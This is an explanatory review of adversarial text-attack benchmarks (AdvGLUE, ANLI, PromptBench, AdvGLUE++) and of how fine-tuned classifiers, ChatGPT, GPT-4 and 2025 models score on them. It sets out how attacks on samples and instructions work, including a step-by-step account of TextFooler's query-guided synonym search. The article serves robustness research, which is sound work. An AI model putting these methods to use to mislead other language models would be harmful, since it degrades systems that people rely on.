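# Robustness of instruction-tuned language models on classic text attack benchmarks

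## What do AdvGLUE, ANLI and PromptBench measure?

A text attack benchmark is a collection of texts that researchers have altered, or written from scratch, so that a language model misclassifies them but a human reader does not. Researchers designed two common ones, ANLI (2019) and AdvGLUE (2021), to fool BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and its close relatives. These models become classifiers through further training on thousands of labelled texts for a single task. From 2023, researchers ran the same tests on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a number of open models. These are mostly far larger than BERT and have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, often followed by training on human preferences. An instruction-tuned model needs only a description of a new task, not labelled texts. The attacks in PromptBench (2023) alter this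 description.

### The five tasks

AdvGLUE takes most of its texts from GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled the suite in *GLUE* (2018) from datasets that other researchers already considered hard. Five of the nine tasks matter here, and three of those (MNLI, QNLI and RTE) are forms of natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Throughout, "sample" means the single text or pair of texts that the model has to classify. The samples in the table come from the appendix of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which prints one from each dataset.

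| Task | Texts from | Decision | One sample | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews | positive or negative | A film maker "who artfully bends technical know-how to the service of psychological insight" | positive |
| QQP | the question site Quora | do two questions mean the same? | "What attributes would have made you highly desirable in ancient Rome?", paired with a question about getting into an IT company | not duplicate |
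| MNLI | ten sources, among them fiction and transcribed speech | implied, contradicted or neutral | Premise: a man from Saint Louis remembers the Cardinals as mostly a losing team. Hypothesis: "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." | contradiction |
| QNLI | Wikipedia | does the sentence answer the question? | "Where did Jebe die?", with a sentence placing his death on the road back to Samarkand | entailment (it does) |
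| RTE | news and Wikipedia | implied or not | Premise: some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians. Hypothesis: "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants." | not entailment |

Random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy on the two-way tasks and 33 per cent on MNLI. The clean data includes some untidy text, such as the second Quora question, which is in capitals and misspells "opportunity".

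### How an attack alters a sample

An adversarial example is a text altered to make a model err, while the correct answer is meant to stay the same. The simplest alterations change single characters. DeepWordBug, a program introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". In one example, it changes "heart" to "herat" in a film review. Many classifiers of the time looked up each word in a fixed dictionary and treated every missing word as the same "unknown" word, so swapping two letters could hide the word that carried the sentiment. TextBugger, a similar program, also splits words with a space ("hu ge") or replaces letters with digits that look like them ("fo01ish").

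Word-level attacks replace words with near-synonyms rather than misspelling them. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which turned a complaint about characters in "impossibly contrived situations" into one about "impossibly engineered circumstances" and changed the classifier's prediction. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to propose words that fit the context. In one example, it replaced "highly" with "inordinately" in a review ending "i highly recommend it", and the attacked model's prediction switched from positive to negative.

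Sentence-level attacks add irrelevant text. StressTest appends a truism, as in "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics and true is true", and CheckList appends a random web link or user handle. The fourth family is human-written examples. Some come from templates devised by linguists or engineers, including templates in CheckList and StressTest. For example, CheckList uses "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" to test whether a model follows the order of events. Other examples are written one at a time by people trying to make a model fail.

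### One search, step by step

TextFooler shows how a word-level attack finds its substitutes. The attacker sees only the probabilities that the model gives to each label. Take the complaint about contrived situations, and suppose that the model gives "negative", the correct label, a probability of 0.95. (The probabilities below are invented for illustration; the procedure is the one that Jin and colleagues describe.)

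1. The program deletes each word in turn and queries the model again. If the probability of "negative" falls to 0.70 without "contrived", that word has an importance of 0.25. When a deletion flips the label outright, the program adds the rise in the other label's probability. It then ranks the words and strikes out function words such as "the".
2. For the most important word it fetches up to 50 candidates from a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers so that synonyms lie close together. Candidates with a cosine similarity below 0.7 drop out.
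3. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one, using a separate model that scores similarity of meaning. Candidates below a set threshold drop out.
5. It queries the model under attack with what is left. If any candidate flips the label, the program takes the one closest in meaning and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of "negative" the most ("engineered", say, at 0.80) and moves on to the next word on the list.

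In the published example, the procedure changed "contrived", "situations" and "totally", replacing the last with "fully". On short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent, altering about a sixth of the words and using 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop came from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues altered the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3 per cent.

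In a direct attack like this, the search queries the model under test. A transfer attack reuses adversarial examples generated against another model, the surrogate. Transfer attacks are much weaker. On SNLI, an older inference dataset built from image captions, a direct attack left the InferSent model with 3.5 per cent accuracy, while examples made against BERT left it with 58.2 per cent. Any benchmark of fixed texts is a transfer attack on every model released after it.

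### How AdvGLUE and ANLI came about

Automatic word substitution often changes a text's meaning. When Li and colleagues gave human judges a mixture of original and altered MNLI pairs, the judges were right on 90 per cent of the originals and 70 per cent of the altered ones. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to build a benchmark without items spoilt in this way. They used 14 attack methods, ten automatic and four human-written, including all those above except DeepWordBug. They ran the automatic attacks on GLUE samples against three surrogate models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.

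AdvGLUE then kept only the generated examples that misled all three surrogate models. It dropped word-level examples that changed more than 15 per cent of the words, and the sentence-level rewrites least similar to their originals. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example, which stayed only if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original one. Filtering removed around 90 per cent of the generated examples. Distracting additions and human-written items skipped this stage because their labels were already secure by construction or from earlier checks. The final test set has 4,978 items: 1,864 for MNLI, 1,420 for SST-2, 968 for QNLI, 422 for QQP and 304 for RTE.

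The labels of AdvGLUE's test set are secret, and developers must submit a model to a server to get a score. Only a much smaller development set can be downloaded, so testers of chat models have used that instead. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used 576 AdvGLUE samples, 78 of them from QQP.

Early models scored far lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. BERT-large averaged 85.8 on GLUE and 33.7 on AdvGLUE, and DeBERTa-large, the best model in the original comparison, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. BERT's drop is partly due to the benchmark's filter, since AdvGLUE kept an automatically generated example only if it misled BERT and RoBERTa.

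In ANLI, people wrote new hypotheses to fool a model instead of altering existing texts. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave each crowd worker a short passage and a target label. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, saw immediately how the model classified it, and tried again until the model got it wrong or the attempts ran out (five in the first of three rounds, ten in the others). Two other people then checked the worker's label, and a third broke ties. The first round used a BERT-large model trained on earlier inference data. The second used a RoBERTa ensemble whose training data included the first round's examples, and the third used a stronger ensemble also trained on the second round's. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles.

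One item from round three describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

The development and test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed. The test sets have 1,000 items in each of the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third. With 3,200 development and 162,865 training items, the total is 169,265 pairs. Later papers sometimes misreport this total; the ChatGPT study just mentioned gives 16,000. By design, the first-round model scores zero on the first-round test set. Because every hypothesis is new, ANLI has no unaltered versions of its examples for comparison. An ANLI score therefore measures how well a model handles hard inference, and it shows how much the adversary lowered accuracy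 only indirectly, through comparison with easier datasets.

### Altering the sample, altering the instruction

A fine-tuned BERT classifier scores each permitted label and returns the highest-scoring one, so it always gives a usable answer. A chat model produces text, so to use one as a classifier, the tester writes an instruction that states the task and the allowed answers, and puts the sample after it. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which first circulated as PromptBench, writes this zero-shot input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the sample. In the few-shot case, solved examples E go between them, giving [P, E, x]; *PromptRobust* uses three examples. The tester then has to extract a label from the output. Usually a short program looks for one of the allowed words, though in the ChatGPT study Wang and colleagues processed some outputs by hand. An output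 that contains none of the allowed labels is an invalid answer.

There are now two places to attack. Suppose that the instruction is "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word." and the sample is "i highly recommend it". An attack on the sample puts "inordinately" for "highly" and leaves the instruction as it was. An attack on the instruction leaves the review untouched and asks whether "this reveiw" is "postive or negative". In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, the two searches look like this:

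sample: choose δ to maximise L( f(x + δ), y )

instruction: choose δ to maximise Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ), summed over all samples (x, y) in the dataset

Here f is the model's response, y the correct label, δ a permitted change to the text, and L a loss that grows as the response moves away from the correct label. The important difference from an attack on a single sample is the sum. The same instruction is used for hundreds of samples, so one bad alteration to it can spoil all their answers, and the search has to find wording that increases the total loss over the whole dataset. PromptBench runs this search with seven existing attacks, including every program described above.

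### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered samples that a model answers correctly under an unaltered instruction. Robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly when the instruction, the sample or both are adversarial. Two measures of loss follow from them:

performance drop = clean accuracy − robust accuracy

performance drop rate (PDR) = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

The absolute drop in score is measured in percentage points. The performance drop rate, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in PromptBench to compare tasks with different baselines, is that drop divided by the model's score before the attack. It is negative if the altered instruction works better than the original.

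Attack success rate is the awkward one, because the same name covers two quantities. In the AdvGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues count only the samples that the model first got right and report the share of those that the attack turned into errors. In the ChatGPT study it is the plain error rate on the adversarial set, including samples that the model would have got wrong anyway, and random guessing scores 50 or 66.7 per cent. Two invented models show how far the measures diverge, on the assumption that no attack ever turns a wrong answer into a right one:

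| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Performance drop | PDR | Attack success, first-right samples only | Attack success, all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.20 | 20% | 28% |
| Model B | 30% | 12% | 18 points | 0.60 | 60% | 88% |

Both models lose 18 points, which is a fifth of model A's original score and three fifths of model B's. Model B looks even worse in the last column, mostly because its score was already low before the attack.

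### Why scale and instruction tuning looked promising

Jin and colleagues had already found in the BERT era that more accurate models were generally harder to attack. On the film reviews, TextFooler left BERT with 11.5 per cent accuracy and a much simpler convolutional network with 2.8. When Nie and colleagues collected ANLI, confirmed model errors fell from 18.3 per cent of the workers' attempts in the first round to 8.6 in the third, even though the third round had more varied passages. The workers also needed more tries. If each improvement in model quality added some resistance, a model many times larger than BERT should be considerably more resistant.

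Other reasons concerned how the models learn. A character attack that depends on "herat" being an unknown word is less effective if the model has already seen the misspelling in raw training text, and Zhu and colleagues suggest deliberately including low-quality text in training for much the same reason. A classifier trained on one dataset also tends to pick up accidental patterns in it, such as a link between negation in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction", and ANLI's writers were in effect trying to exploit such patterns. Instruction tuning addresses this weakness, because a model that has trained on many tasks and is given each new one as a description has less opportunity to learn the quirks of any one dataset.

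None of this amounted to a test, and Wang and colleagues posed an open question at the start of their ChatGPT study: "Are large foundation models all we need for robustness?" The earlier evidence also could not show how a chat model would behave when its instruction was misspelt or reworded, because a fine-tuned BERT classifier receives no instruction.

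## How did ChatGPT and GPT-4 score on AdvGLUE?

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested it and nine other language models zero-shot on the 576 samples of AdvGLUE's development set. The set has 148 samples each for SST-2 and QNLI, 121 for MNLI, 81 for RTE and 78 for QQP. Larger tests were impractical because OpenAI did not yet offer an API for ChatGPT. All the ChatGPT results come from the 13 February version.

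### ChatGPT against nine other models

Among the other models, DeBERTa-L and BART-L are small classifiers fine-tuned on inference data. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM are open text generators without instruction tuning, while Flan-T5 is an open model that is instruction-tuned. text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT. The table gives error rates in per cent, so lower is better, and the last column is the unweighted average of the five tasks.

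| Model | Parameters (billions) | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| DeBERTa-L | 0.4 | 66.9 | 39.7 | 64.5 | 46.6 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| BART-L | 0.4 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Flan-T5-L | 11 | 40.5 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 51.0 |
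| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 52.7 | 56.4 | 59.5 | 54.0 | 48.1 | 54.1 |
| OPT | 66 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 60.3 | 52.7 | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 | 46.0 | 28.2 | 54.6 | 45.3 | 35.8 | 42.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 43.5 |
| ChatGPT | 175 | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 29.9 |

ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every task. Its lead was about 10 points on QQP and RTE, and 12 on MNLI. On SST-2 the lead was a single review, as ChatGPT got 59 of the 148 wrong and Flan-T5 got 60 wrong.

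Outside OpenAI's three models, the average error rates lie between 51.0 and 57.6 per cent, close to the 53.3 per cent expected from random guessing. GPT-J and BLOOM have identical error rates on all five tasks, although BLOOM is about thirty times larger, and Flan-T5 matches both of them on QQP, QNLI and RTE. These models probably gave the same answer to nearly every sample of a task, so that their error rate is the share of samples with a different label. If so, their results are weak evidence about robustness, because the models could not yet do the tasks from an instruction alone and had no accuracy for an attack to reduce.

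Size alone does not seem to make a model robust, since BLOOM has as many parameters as ChatGPT and scores no better than chance in the table. Wang, Hu and colleagues point to instruction tuning instead, because Flan-T5 did as well as most of the larger models. The table lists Flan-T5 at 11 billion parameters, but that is the size of the largest version, and the "large" version named in the table has under one billion. Instruction tuning also did not help equally on every task. On QQP, text-davinci-003 made nearly twice as many errors as text-davinci-002, and more than random guessing would. Since text-davinci-003 did better than text-davinci-002 on the other four tasks, it probably had trouble with the QQP instruction, which asked for "equivalent" or "not_equivalent".

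In some published examples, ChatGPT ignored the altered text, but in others it did not. It correctly classified "holden caulfield did it better" as negative despite a random web link at the end, while text-davinci-003 answered "positive". But on a question about the water said to hide Genghis Khan's burial site, preceded by a random user handle, ChatGPT wrongly decided that the accompanying sentence did not contain the answer (a river). It also judged that a question about the best things in "Hog Kong" differed in meaning from one about the best thing in Hong Kong.

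The study has no scores for the same texts before anyone altered them. An error rate of 39.9 per cent on film reviews could mean that the alterations fooled ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT was poor at judging short film reviews to begin with. Zhu and colleagues later ran ChatGPT on unaltered GLUE samples with their own instructions, which allows a rough comparison:

| ChatGPT accuracy, % | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
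|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GLUE samples (Zhu and colleagues) | 92.9 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| AdvGLUE samples (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | 60.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 70.1 |

The average loss is about 12 points. More than half of it comes from SST-2, where ChatGPT lost 33 points, while there was no loss on QQP. The two studies used different samples and instructions, so the comparison is rough, but the same pattern appears in the better-controlled results below.

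Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested translation, a task with no fixed set of labels. They asked five models to translate 30 AdvGLUE texts into Chinese and compared the output with translations they had written themselves. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, ChatGPT scored 26.3, two dedicated translation models scored 18.1 and 15.2, and text-davinci-003 scored highest at 30.6. The researchers describe ChatGPT's translations as readable even where the English contained attacks. The test can't show much more than that, because it used only 30 texts and had no clean versions for comparison.

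### Clean and attacked scores side by side

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing comparison a few months later. It evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight subjects, including toxicity, privacy and adversarial robustness, using the 1 March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 and the 14 March 2023 release of GPT-4. The first author had also led the work on AdvGLUE. The scores come from the full AdvGLUE test set, and for each task the team also ran the models on the corresponding unaltered GLUE samples.

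The comparison also includes the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard, a fine-tuned classifier. Each GPT model was tested with three versions of the instruction. The short version states the task in a sentence or two and lists the allowed answers, and the longer version explains the task in more detail. The version with a warning adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, saying that an adversary may have inserted typos, grammar errors or synonyms and that the model should ignore them. The drops in the table are differences between the averages printed in the paper, and in three rows they are slightly larger than the drops the paper prints.

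| Model and instruction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Performance drop | Invalid answers, clean | Invalid answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short | 87.61 | 78.18 | 9.43 | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| GPT-4, longer | 83.72 | 74.75 | 8.97 | 0.02% | 1.16% |
| GPT-4, with warning | 88.32 | 78.41 | 9.91 | 0.14% | 0.34% |
| GPT-3.5, short | 79.14 | 67.37 | 11.77 | 1.09% | 2.12% |
| GPT-3.5, longer | 74.23 | 63.24 | 10.99 | 2.26% | 5.32% |
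| GPT-3.5, with warning | 78.49 | 64.06 | 14.43 | 2.62% | 9.82% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 92.66 | 65.77 | 26.89 | – | – |

The fine-tuned model was the most accurate on clean text, more than 4 points ahead of GPT-4 and 13 ahead of GPT-3.5. Under attack it lost 27 points and fell just behind GPT-3.5 and well behind GPT-4. The performance drop rate was 0.29 for the fine-tuned model, 0.15 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4, using each GPT model's best instruction. The GPT models therefore lost much less accuracy under attack, but they still lost some. GPT-4 under attack was about as accurate as GPT-3.5 on clean text.

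GPT-3.5's small average advantage over the fine-tuned model depends on its QQP result, without which the two models would be level. With the short instruction, GPT-3.5 was ahead by 12 points on QQP and by 2 to 4 points on SST-2, QNLI and RTE. *DecodingTrust* splits MNLI according to whether the texts come from genres in MNLI's training data, and GPT-3.5 trailed on both parts, scoring 57.7 against 64.0 per cent on one and 53.0 against 57.9 per cent on the other.

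GPT-4's losses were also uneven. With the short instruction it lost 17.5 points on SST-2 and 13 on each half of MNLI, but only 8 on QNLI and 6 on RTE. On QQP it scored 92.2 per cent on the altered questions and 91.9 on the originals. The rough comparison for ChatGPT showed the same pattern, with a large loss on film reviews and none on paired questions.

Wang, Xu and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa to filter AdvGLUE's automatic examples. The fine-tuned model probably shares more weaknesses with those two models than GPT-4 does, so its 27-point drop partly reflects this filtering. GPT-4's 10-point drop came from attacks aimed at other, much smaller models, and it lost considerably more points to attacks that Wang, Chen and colleagues generated against newer open models.

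### What the wording of the instruction changed

Wang, Chen and colleagues concluded that neither a more detailed instruction nor a warning made much difference to robustness. This is a fair summary of the averages. GPT-4's robust accuracy ranged from 74.75 to 78.41 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 63.24 to 67.37, and the performance drops changed little, except for GPT-3.5's with the warning.

Scores on single tasks changed much more. On QQP, the longer instruction, which was meant to help, cut GPT-3.5's score from 82.0 to 56.2 per cent on the altered questions and from 85.4 to 61.1 per cent on the unaltered ones. The fall of over 24 points on unaltered questions was about seven times the fall the attacks caused under the short instruction. Because clean and robust accuracy fell together, the performance drop hardly reflects the decline. The longer instruction also lowered GPT-4's score on clean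 QQP by 10 points.

The warning raised GPT-4's score on altered film reviews, its weakest area, from 69.9 to 75.1 per cent, but lower scores on QQP and QNLI offset most of that gain. GPT-3.5 did worse with the warning on four of the six columns. About 2 per cent of its answers to altered samples were invalid with the short instruction, compared with almost 10 per cent with the warning, when invalid answers made up more than a quarter of all its errors. GPT-3.5 often responded that the sentence was jumbled, unclear or ungrammatical instead of classifying it. That may be a reasonable response to a text full of errors after a warning about errors, but it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

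GPT-4 rarely refused in this way. Its invalid answers never made up much more than 1 per cent of the total, and typically labelled a film review "neutral" when the instruction allowed only "positive" or "negative". Attacks made GPT-3.5 worse at following the instruction as well as at judging the text. With each of the three wordings of the instruction, its invalid answers at least roughly doubled between clean and altered samples, whereas GPT-4's rate of invalid answers did not change with the short instruction.

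### Which attacks got through

Changing a single word was sometimes enough to cause a wrong answer. In one film review, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" changed GPT-4's prediction from right to wrong. In an inference item, misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" changed a correct "no" to "yes". However, these examples were not typical of the most effective attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported the success rate of each attack method, averaged over tasks, and the table lists most of the methods.

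| Attack | What it does | Success against GPT-4, % | Success against GPT-3.5, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | misspells words | 9.4 | 19.5 |
| TextFooler | substitutes near-synonyms | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-ATTACK | substitutes words that BERT proposes | 23.7 | 31.0 |
| SememePSO | substitutes words from a lexical database | 20.9 | 31.7 |
| AdvFever | rewrites sentences by fixed rules | 27.5 | 39.1 |
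| StressTest, automatic | appends truisms | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| CheckList, automatic | adds random links and handles | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| StressTest, human-written | tests reasoning with templates | 29.4 | 49.0 |
| CheckList, human-written | tests language skills with templates | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| ANLI | uses hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model | 36.8 | 61.1 |

Sentence-level attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 31.61 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.79 per cent for word-level attacks (including TextBugger's misspellings) and 19.61 per cent for human-written items. Synonym attacks had been highly effective when aimed directly at fine-tuned BERT, but truisms and stray web links transferred better to GPT-4 than carefully chosen near-synonyms. Substitute words are chosen to exploit the weaknesses of the surrogate model, which GPT-4 may not share. Irrelevant text does not depend on any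 particular model's vocabulary, so it loses less of its effect when transferred.

Misspelling was the weakest automatic attack, succeeding 9.4 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and 19.5 per cent against GPT-3.5. This fits the expectation that training on raw text makes character-level attacks less effective.

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the human-written items. The attack success rate fell from 42.5 to 12.3 per cent for CheckList's templates, from 10.5 per cent to zero for AdvSQuAD items, which add a distracting sentence to a reading passage, and from 61.1 to 36.8 per cent for ANLI items. ANLI items have to be difficult for a reader, so the gain there probably has more to do with better language understanding than with resistance to attacks. Automatic alterations leave the underlying task as easy as before, and GPT-4's improvement on them was smaller, usually between 5 and 13 percentage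 points.

### Why another paper has GPT-4 at 66.91

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4 averaged 66.91 per cent on AdvGLUE with unaltered instructions, more than 11 points below the best result in *DecodingTrust*. Their clean score is 81.48 per cent, so the drop is 14.57 points, compared with 9.90 in *DecodingTrust*.

The two papers tested different samples and used different instructions. Zhu and colleagues' AdvGLUE scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on the 576-item development set (94 of 148 reviews, 55 of 78 question pairs, and so on), whereas *DecodingTrust* reports on the test set, which is almost nine times larger. On unaltered QNLI samples, GPT-4 scored 64.5 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' test and 87.8 in *DecodingTrust*, a difference of 23 points before any attack. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the attacks lowered GPT-4's QNLI score by less than 2 further points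 but lowered its SST-2 score from 96.1 to 63.5 per cent.

Wang, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the same samples and instructions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. Their comparison is more reliable than one across papers, which can reverse the order of the models. On the same 576 items, ChatGPT averaged 70.1 per cent in the February study and GPT-4 averaged 66.9 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' later one.

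Scores can also differ between releases of the same model, so a figure for "GPT-3.5" applies only to the release tested. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) ran AdvGLUE samples, together with altered instructions from PromptBench, on successive releases of OpenAI's models. The GPT-3.5 release labelled 1106 did worse on these classification tests than both the release before it and the one after.

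### Newer models on the same samples

The most recent large set of AdvGLUE results comes from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a safety, security and privacy testing platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. It uses the same 576 development samples as the 2023 ChatGPT study. Deniz and colleagues tested the commercial models in November and December 2025, sending each sample once with output randomness turned off. Their tables use names such as "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5", but an appendix shows that the models were the smaller, cheaper versions GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. The table below uses the full names and adds the two 2023 results for comparison. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is again a plain average.

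| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2023 (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | 60.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4, 2023 (Zhu and colleagues) | 63.5 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 71.8 | 50.4 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 71.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 53.7 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.5 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 76.8 |
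| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 80.4 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 79.1 | 86.4 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.3 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 80.4 | 90.1 | 79.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.1 | 80.8 | 65.3 | 79.7 | 96.3 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 79.1 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 | 83.3 | 86.8 | 81.8 | 90.1 | 85.4 |

The best of these models answers 85 per cent of the samples correctly, about 15 points more than ChatGPT did in early 2023. Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, beats every commercial model in the test except Gemini 3 Flash. But GPT-4o averages only a point more than the first ChatGPT, and on QQP only two of the eight newer models, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, beat ChatGPT's 82.0 per cent. The clearest gains are on RTE and QNLI. Scores on film reviews still range from 63.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 85.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

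The MNLI scores may not be comparable across studies. GPT-4o scored 50.4 per cent, 17 points below the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is unlikely to be a real decline. QCRI's documentation for the test describes two possible answers, entailment and no entailment, although MNLI has three labels. If the program scores answers that way, its MNLI task differs somewhat from the one in the 2023 studies, which also affects the averages. Without MNLI, GPT-4o would average 76.3 per cent and the February 2023 ChatGPT 70.7 per cent.

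Deniz and colleagues did not test the models on the unaltered originals of these samples. They once call AdvGLUE the "clean" condition, in contrast to the stronger attacks of AdvGLUE++, but AdvGLUE is itself adversarial. Their results therefore show that newer small models do better on altered texts, but not how much of the remaining 15 to 30 per cent error rate comes from the alterations. Nobody appears to have published AdvGLUE scores for the full-size GPT-5 or for the strongest models of late 2026.

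## Did attacks aimed at newer models undo the gain?

On AdvGLUE, GPT-4 lost about 10 points and the best fine-tuned classifier lost 27. But the automatic attacks behind both figures were designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-4 is a different kind of model. When researchers aimed similar attacks at instruction-tuned models and tested GPT-4 on the resulting texts, it lost 24 to 32 points. Part of that increase is probably real, and the rest probably comes from texts whose correct answer changed when the words were altered.

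### The selection effect

Wang, Xu and colleagues kept an automatically generated example only if it misled all three of their surrogate models. This test removed between 41 per cent (MNLI) and 64 per cent (QNLI) of word-level examples, more than any later check. It was meant to find weaknesses that several models share, but all three surrogates belong to the BERT family.

This flatters a model from outside the family, because an example that would have fooled GPT-4 but not RoBERTa never entered the benchmark.

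Wang, Xu and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that a model could top the leaderboard by making different errors from the surrogates instead of fewer. They reply that the examples must also work against other models, because ELECTRA, which was pre-trained differently, averaged 41.7 on AdvGLUE against RoBERTa's 50.2. This is weak evidence that the examples would transfer to a model as different as GPT-4. ELECTRA is another BERT-type text encoder and was fine-tuned on the same GLUE data. It also scored below RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE, and matched or beat it on the other three tasks.

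Fixed texts have a more general limit, whichever surrogate they come from. Let S(x) be all the permitted alterations of a sample x that leave its correct answer y unchanged, and let x* be the one alteration that the benchmark happens to contain. Then, averaging over N samples,

(1/N) Σ min over x′ in S(x) of 1[f(x′) = y]  ≤  (1/N) Σ 1[f(x*) = y]

where 1[...] is 1 if the model f answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The left side is accuracy under the worst permitted alteration, and the right side is the benchmark score. A transfer attack can therefore show that a model is at most so robust, but never that it is at least so robust. The inequality also needs x* to belong to S(x). If the alteration changed the correct answer, the score can fall below the model's true worst case and no longer bounds anything.

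### How AdvGLUE++ works

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by building AdvGLUE++, a set of attacks on instruction-tuned models. They started from unaltered GLUE samples, using the whole development sets of SST-2 and RTE and 1,000 samples each from QQP, QNLI and the two halves of MNLI. They generated the attacks against three open surrogate models descended from Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca-7B was further trained on instruction data that GPT-3.5 generated, Vicuna-13B was further trained on conversations that users had shared, and StableVicuna-13B is a Vicuna with additional training on human preferences.

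Wang, Chen and colleagues ran five word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack. The first four also appear in AdvGLUE, and SemAttack finds its substitutes by optimisation under a constraint on meaning. All five use the model's probability for each label to choose their changes. A BERT classifier outputs these probabilities directly, but an instruction-tuned model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the team put the sample after the instruction and used only the probabilities of the label words.

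If Alpaca gives a negative review a probability of 0.70 for "negative" and 0.10 for "positive" (invented numbers), a synonym that moves these to 0.45 and 0.30 counts as progress, although the answer is still right. If a synonym makes "positive" more likely than "negative", Alpaca, the surrogate, answers wrongly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then received the finished texts without further search. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the short instruction.

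| Model | Samples | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, training genres | MNLI, other genres | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | unaltered | 87.4 | 91.9 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 94.4 | 87.61 |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE | 69.9 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 | 88.8 | 78.18 |
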